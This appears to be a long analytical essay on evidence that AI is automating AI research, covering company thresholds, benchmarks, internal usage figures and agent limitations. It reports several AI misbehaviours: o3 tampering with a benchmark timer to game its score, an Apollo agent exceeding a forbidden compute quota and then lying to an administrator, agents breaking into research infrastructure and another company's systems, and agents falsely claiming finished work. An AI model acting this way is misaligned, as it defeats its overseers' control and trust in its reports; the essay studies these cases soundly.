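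The 52-fold gain in training efficiency almost certainly doesn't carry over to frontier training, where a gain that size would by itself exceed the 35-fold annual growth in effective scaling that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. Code that can be made 52 times faster was very inefficient to begin with, and engineers have already spent years tuning the programs that train frontier models. The same skill applied to tuned code might save a few per cent, which at that scale is still a lot of money.

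Faster code is also only one part of research. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the overall effect of speeding up part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Let half of a research project be work that AI makes 52 times as fast, and let the other half stay as it was. The project then speeds up by

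1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52) ≈ 1.96

so even this extraordinary gain would not quite double the pace. The remaining half would take up nearly all of the time. This is how a test score can shoot up while a company's verdict on the same ability stays where it was.

It also shows why the tests stopped being very useful to Anthropic. As on RE-Bench, a low score could help rule out that a model can do AI research autonomously, but a very high score doesn't establish whether it can.

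### "Not reached" and "cannot rule out"

When a company says a model is below a threshold, it may mean that the model clearly lacks the ability, or only that nobody has shown the model has it. Google's policy has a separate label for uncertain cases. If a model passes an alert threshold and Google's evidence can't exclude that it has also reached the critical capability level (CCL), Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies the safeguards anyway.

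Google DeepMind has used these categories in other fields. At first it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only later analysis settled whether it had. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but it solved none of 13 more realistic ones, so Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the critical level. In AI research, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold. Under Google's own categories this is a firm "not reached", though the result is subject to all the weaknesses of RE-Bench.

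On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. In the same notice, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already said much the same about Claude Opus 4.5.

Under the 2025 policy, which was still in force, a company that could not show its model was below the threshold had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic maintained that it could show Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It nevertheless published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report covers much of what the affirmative case would have contained, so whether the model had formally crossed the threshold made less practical difference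 than one might expect.

The subjectivity of Anthropic's judgement matters for the red line because the Beijing signatories asked for a convincing demonstration, and a judgement that the company itself finds too subjective is hardly that. It is evidence that Anthropic's methods for determining whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher were becoming inadequate, but not that the model could do so.

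Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. A charitable reading is that a threshold nobody can assess with confidence is a poor basis for decisions, and that replacing one junior researcher was never the real danger. A less charitable reading is that the company removed the threshold just as its models reached it. The dates fit both readings. Either way, the public no longer gets regular assessments against a threshold low enough to be informative.

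### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic answers the new questions in its later system cards. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This comparison is a sensible way to save effort, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the last full assessment. The same is true of Google's reasoning about Gemini 3.5 Flash.

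In summer 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, another of its models, but "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. The model also did not meet the condition on faster progress. Of the 2026 findings, the one on substitution is the most relevant to the red line, because research staff supply most of the expert assistance that a system would have to do without to cross it.

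The condition on progress looks closer to being met. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

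If the pace of progress doubled, it would be hard to show that AI was the cause. Progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, and Anthropic was growing quickly in 2026. Nobody can observe how much progress it would have made that year without Claude. Anthropic's definition therefore requires only that it be "plausible" that automation was a substantial cause. This is a suitable standard for a precaution because it doesn't let the company wait for proof, though it does let the company decide what is plausible.

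Google also moved away from test scores in its assessments, most clearly in October's broad internal assessment of Gemini 4 Argon. In its 2025 framework, Google had argued that an outsider might put more effort than Google into getting a model to help with weapons, but that nobody was likely to put more effort into using Google's models for AI research. The company's own progress is therefore good evidence of what its models can do, and Google allowed itself to base its alert thresholds on that progress instead of on test scores.

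The argument is sound, and it has an uncomfortable consequence. The better the evidence becomes, the fewer people outside the company can check it.

### Companies marking their own work

In each of these cases, the company that built the model also wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran most of them and announced the result. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. If a model reached Critical, the same people would have to stop developing their main product. This very likely affects how they read a borderline result.

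The companies' best defence for assessing their own models is that nobody else could, because outsiders don't have OpenAI's private code or Anthropic's record of how long projects take. The companies' incentives are also mixed, since they like to tell investors how much of their research they have automated. This supports their role in collecting the evidence but doesn't explain why they should also judge it.

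METR, an outside evaluator whose scaffold Google used for RE-Bench, spent 15 days testing earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to OpenAI's published summary, METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half with a 50 per cent success rate, and that o4-mini could do so for tasks of about an hour and a quarter. These time horizons were longer than METR had projected from earlier models, but far shorter than the month or more that OpenAI gives as the length of a real research project, so the outside result supports the company's verdict.

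METR detected attempted reward hacking in about 1 per cent of all o3's task runs. In 5 of 24 runs of one RE-Bench task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that its program seemed to finish almost at once. METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but warned that if tests are run only after training, outsiders can give only limited assurances, partly because a model might hide what it can do.

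Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has evidence on whether AI systems act without permission, which the company thresholds don't cover. In one of its scenarios, an agent had 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent training job, and was told not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota of a second agent working under it to 500 and gave it the job. When a system administrator asked about the unusual use, the first agent claimed that it had stayed within the original limit. This is a small example of an AI system taking computing resources for a training run after people had expressly refused them, but it doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary work, because Apollo gives them a goal and pushes them hard towards it.

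Outside testers, whom Google DeepMind does not name, examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but unable to carry out complicated sabotage consistently. They did not check Google DeepMind's assessment of whether the model could automate AI research, which the company based on its own RE-Bench runs.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines that section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, is the closest outside check to an audit of a threshold decision. Anthropic gave METR a confidential document with some of the evidence behind its claims, including an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR could compare these with its own measurements of Claude models. This improves on testing a finished model from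 outside because the reviewers could see part of the company's reasoning, though they still depended on Anthropic to choose what to share.

The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Both can be true, because a company can reach the correct verdict on several models in a row when all of them are well below the threshold. The quality of its process will matter only when a model is near or above it.

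Anthropic has since given outsiders a somewhat larger role in its assessments. Its 2026 policy provides for at least one expert with no stake in the company to review its Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on the policy, the power to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

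## AI at work on AI development, in trials and inside companies

By 2025, AI was already making small improvements to real AI systems, with people directing the work. These cases provide a different kind of evidence from benchmarks and companies' own assessments, and they show fairly clearly which parts of the job people still did themselves.

### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced a coding agent that had shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the method, which imitates evolution. The agent takes promising programs from a database and gives them to two Gemini models, a fast one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that makes better suggestions. The models write new versions, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. The best versions go back into the database as starting points for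 the next round.

Training a model consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, using low-level routines called kernels. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split one of these multiplications into smaller ones. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The gap between those two figures comes from the kernel's small share of the total. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 ≈ 81 per cent of the time, a saving of 19 per cent. If this saved 1 per cent of all training time, the kernel originally took up about

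1 / 0.19 ≈ 5 per cent

of the total. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only another 4 per cent.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. It made one version of FlashAttention, another kernel used in language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster.

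AlphaEvolve improved code and hardware in these cases but did not change the models' weights. The Gemini result is a real example of the case described earlier, in which a model speeds up its successor's training code.

People chose what to improve. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team tries to find critical pieces of code where a speed-up would have the most impact. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer then has to supply a starting program, the evaluator, and instructions based on expert advice. Chip designers also checked the new circuit for correctness.

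An evaluator for a kernel is fairly easy to write, since a faster program with the same output is better. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Improving a frontier model is often closer to the mathematical work, because no single score can establish that a language model has got better.

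Experts chose AlphaEvolve's problems, defined success and decided whether to use its answers. This counts as human assistance, so these results do not cross the red line.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to the red line because it works on itself. Its name refers to a program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version wasn't possible until language-model agents became powerful enough, and the Darwin version tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

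The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive holds more than the best agent so far, a change with no immediate benefit can still lead to a useful one several generations later.

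The scaffold improves here, while the language model's weights stay the same. A better scaffold can produce large gains, such as Famou-Agent's 16-point rise on MLE-bench.

People wrote the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and the agents could not change them. The researchers left that ability for future work, and others have since worked on it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem.

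These are real examples of the earlier case, an agent that edits its own scaffold, which could cross the red line on either reading. A person starts the process and supplies the model and the computer, but the agent makes the edits. If "system" includes the scaffold, a Darwin Gödel Machine that produces a better coding agent than the one it started with has created a system of greater ability. The only remaining argument that it did not cross the line is that people assisted it by writing the selection rules, and that argument gets weaker as later systems take over more of those rules. The earlier objection, that a better scaffold is too small a change to count, is stronger.

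### METR's trial with experienced developers

Most AI help with AI development consists of an engineer asking a model for code and checking the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether this saves time in a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and found that AI tools made developers slower.

The researchers recruited 16 developers with moderate experience of AI tools. The developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. Each developer did about 15 tasks, so the researchers could compare the same people with and without AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

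| | Change in completion time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of work. These developers knew their projects extremely well, so a model could add little to their knowledge, and the projects' high standards may have required a lot of corrections to its output. The researchers examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the result, including project size, quality standards and the developers' experience with AI. The trial was also small, with 16 developers, and the models of early 2025 are far behind those of 2026.

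The developers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss as out of date. After doing the work, they believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when the work had taken almost a fifth longer. A better model may well speed developers up, but it doesn't obviously make them better at estimating the gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey put their productivity gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. They find the size of such estimates hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

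### Counting the work that AI does

Companies have tried to get around the problem by counting how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, the share of code written by AI rose from 25 per cent in October 2024 to 50 per cent in late 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, according to TechSpot.

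Such percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders had earlier said that Claude wrote 90 per cent or more of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. Anthropic later said that the 90 per cent includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent covers only lines merged for production use. It considers the 80 per cent conservative because its system misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically.

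The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about developers' estimates.

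Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful to customers, but the company would probably have left the errors alone without Claude, so the fixes did not bring the next model four years closer.

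In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure that is closer to the red line. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated with staff in more than 90 per cent of the work. It did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

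Anthropic worked out these percentages from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A model that rates its own contribution might overstate it, or might miss a conversation in which an engineer rescued the project.

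A share of the work can also rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. Imagine a team with 100 tasks, of which Claude leads one. The team then gives Claude 34 new chores that it would previously have skipped. Claude's share is now

35 / 134 ≈ 26 per cent

and people still lead the same 99 tasks as before. This is unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's increase, but the percentage alone can't rule it out.

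### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

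By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. These figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents but, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, they do not show how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total.

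OpenAI's data on interventions are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition of an intern, which includes human direction, but it means agents regularly needed help with jobs of less than a working day. Success rates rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged which attempts had succeeded, so OpenAI's figures share a weakness with Anthropic's.

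In January researchers mainly used agents to write code. By August they also relied on them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, and the number of questions in one of the main internal support channels had fallen. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

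Neither an AI intern that needs direction nor a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision crosses the red line. But the way people use AI has changed since 2025, when METR's developers used it as a tool inside their editors. People at these companies increasingly give AI a whole task and return to it later.

Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. A company can choose which measure to publish and when to stop. The rest of OpenAI's account is somewhat more credible because the company also reported its intervention rate, which doesn't make its agents look good.

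### Why 80 per cent of the code is not 80 per cent of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours from idea to conclusion, and AI writes code ten times as fast as a person. The table compares three cases. In the second and third, AI writes only the easier 80 per cent of the lines, which used to take half the coding time. In the third, review also takes twice as long, because the team didn't write most of the code and the reviewer has to work out what it does.

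| Step | Without AI | AI writes all the code | AI writes the easier 80% | The same, with slower review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and design the experiment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Write and debug code | 40 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| Review code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Run the experiment | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Interpret the results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total hours | 100 | 64 | 82 | 92 |
| Speed-up | | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.09 |

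So a team can truthfully report that AI writes 80 per cent of its code even though its projects finish only 9 per cent faster. Even if every other step took no time, the experiment would still need 30 hours, so the project could be at most 3.3 times as fast without more or better chips.

At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. After testing it on past changes, the company estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Replacing human reviewers with such a system would ease the bottleneck but remove a human check. Much of the remaining human assistance, in the Beijing clause's sense, consists of slow steps like this one.

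Anthropic replies to the slow-step argument that researchers can direct several other experiments while one runs. In the 80 per cent case with normal review, people's own working time falls from 70 hours to 52 per project, so the same staff could handle about 1.35 times as many projects. This exceeds the 1.22 in the table, but it requires more chips because each project still needs 30 hours of experiments. Anthropic also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. If so, AI saves time in the part of research that matters most. However, the company also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, which suggests that choosing among them is becoming another slow step.

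### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

When AI speeds up AI research, the next model arrives sooner or is better, and can then speed up research a little more. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. New ideas might become harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them, so Cunningham and colleagues disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who claimed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

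Their test multiplies the strengths of three links in the loop:

- The return to research: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1 per cent. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computation to train a model of the same ability.
- The value of better models to research: how much research effort rises when models improve.
- The value of better algorithms to models: how much models improve when algorithms become more efficient.

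If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If it is less than 1, the effect of each round fades.

They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From past models they estimate the third at about 6.5. The value of the middle link, r, is the great unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

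1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

One extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive.

For a rough estimate of the real value, they take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assume that AI gave no clear benefit in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of that date. The average gain per point is then

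4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. At 15 per cent per point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet.

The true figure could well be lower than 9 per cent, because the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and refers to people's output, while research also depends on computing power. If the real gain was twofold, research became about 4 per cent more productive per point.

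A loop that can't sustain itself may still have a large effect. With a gain of 9 per cent per point, the product of the three links is about 0.6. In this model, a permanent 1 per cent increase in human research effort first makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. Better models then add 0.6 per cent, the next round adds 0.36, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent

The feedback would multiply the effect of human research by 2.5 without ever leading to runaway growth. With the twofold gain, the multiplier would be about 1.4.

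The conclusion is also less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and the benefit has probably grown along the way. If AI had made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent figure would be

(4 / 1.5)^(1/6) ≈ 1.18

or 18 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

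The threshold could also be wrong. One of the estimates they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the first link would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. But research inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs means a lower return to research, which raises the threshold again.

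Several other obstacles could weaken the loop over time. Better algorithms may only help when combined with more computing power, and AI may quickly use up the easy improvements. Some parts of the process also have a limit. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed, however capable the agent working on it. Progress might therefore speed up while AI improves the parts it can, then stall when the other parts become the bottleneck. The kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up is a small example, since it accounts for about 5 per cent of training time and even a large speed-up would shorten training only slightly.

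Self-sustaining acceleration, like the companies' speed thresholds, is a separate question from the red line. The condition for it holds the number of human researchers constant, and those researchers could be giving expert help throughout. A loop strength below 1 is therefore reassuring about the speed of progress, but it does not show that people are still needed.

### Improvement without approval

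The companies mostly measure assistance, so evidence on approval comes from incidents and monitoring. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, most conspicuously when OpenAI's models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

The improvement half of the red line concerns whether an agent has used unauthorised access to make a model better. In an account of its research, OpenAI reports that it discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure and, on 20 July, temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. Neither OpenAI in that account nor Ghaffary reports that the agents trained or altered a model. The incident is still relevant because an agent that can break into training systems has got past one of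 the controls that would stop it from starting its own training run. The earlier Apollo Research scenario, in which an agent raised a computing quota to complete a training job, is closer to the wording of the clause, but Apollo staged it.

Anthropic's monitoring figures raise a different difficulty with approval. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A blocked decision was not necessarily an attempt to break the rules, since a cautious monitor also stops harmless actions. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

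At this scale, people approve goals and general permissions, and software approves almost everything else. Whether this counts as "explicit human approval" depends on how specific the approval must be. The agents' work is approved if authorising the research project is enough, but if people must authorise each change that improves a model, they would need to identify those changes among a billion decisions.

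## The capabilities that were missing

When the agents of 2024 and 2025 failed research tests, it was often because they stopped too soon, used up the machine's memory, settled on a poor idea or cheated to raise the score, and seldom because they knew too little about machine learning. Somebody usually has to step in when this happens, so most of these weaknesses bear on the assistance condition of the red line.

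### Working on one problem for a long time

Starace and colleagues read several agents' logs from PaperBench, the test of replicating papers. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished the replication or met a problem it couldn't solve. None of the agents worked out how best to use the time they had. They wrote reasonable plans with many steps but didn't carry them out.

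Stopping early matters little for the red line, because any person or simple program can tell an agent to continue. When an agent fails to carry out a plan, someone who understands the research has to guide it, so that failure matters more.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also notes that agents often seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step. METR therefore measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent.

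METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

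chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The time horizon is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks:

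| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The intervals are wide, and the values depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of only 138 minutes. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the figures in the table are approximate.

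A success rate of 50 per cent is far too low for a system that has to work alone. When METR measured GPT-5 on the earlier tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was a little over two and a quarter hours, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about 25 minutes. Those two values imply that b is about 0.8, and a rough extrapolation of the same curve would put the 99 per cent horizon at around half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

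Suppose that building a successor takes 20 tasks in a row and that an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing them all is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2 per cent

An agent that detects its failures can try again, but retrying only helps with tasks it sometimes completes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person would have to do the tasks it always failed.

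The estimates for the newest models rest on very few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the others. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that five tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

The tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

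In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks less impressive. The later rise from 60 to 320 minutes does not, because in that range each doubling of human time makes tasks harder by a similar amount.

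The models of 2026 have greatly narrowed this gap, at least on tidy tasks. Judging by a comparison in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of roughly 11 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass the 16-hour limit. In November 2026 METR published a new round of tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

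Progress on real work seems slower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds much shorter horizons inside the companies. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. The comparison is loose, because the company data cover whatever work people chose to hand over to AI. But it agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks and with OpenAI's report that people often had to intervene in jobs of four to eight hours.

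### Memory, time and recovery from mistakes

In the Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench, agents lost many attempts because they managed resources poorly. Chan and colleagues found that agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run. The agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take. One scaffold, MLAB, let the model open files thousands of lines long, which used up the limited amount of text the model could take in at once.

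The agents also neglected the tool for checking whether their predictions file was valid, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. GPT-4o with its best scaffold produced a valid file in only 55 per cent of attempts. Agents could do well where a familiar method worked, but struggled to find faults in their code and recover from mistakes.

An engineer with ordinary computer skills could fix a full disk, so by Clymer and colleagues' rule of thumb, help with that hardly counts as the expert assistance that matters for the red line. Finding out why a model trains badly does take expertise, and on a frontier run a fault that goes unnoticed overnight can waste a lot of money.

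Agents improved quickly in this area. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, attributes the growth in those horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. By mid-2026, agents could keep a research project running for days.

The best evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had a virtual machine, full web access, GPU rental credits and $3,000 to spend on using the model.

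The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. In one run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers patched. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

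Managing a budget remained a weakness. Both agents could check their money, computing power and time at any moment, yet both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviews still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out ideas, so it had little left to test the chosen one properly.

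Kirgis and colleagues think models judge time badly because they learned from people, who work at a different speed. An agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours but doesn't seem to account for this. They also found that agents still stop early. In PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small language models, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

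### Choosing what to try and when to give up

On RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answer, so those tests could hardly detect a lack of research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues designed their study to expose such a lack. In what they call a shadow evaluation, the agent works on the same question as the researchers, without access to their paper or findings, and those researchers then grade its work. The answer cannot be in the model's training data, because nobody has published it.

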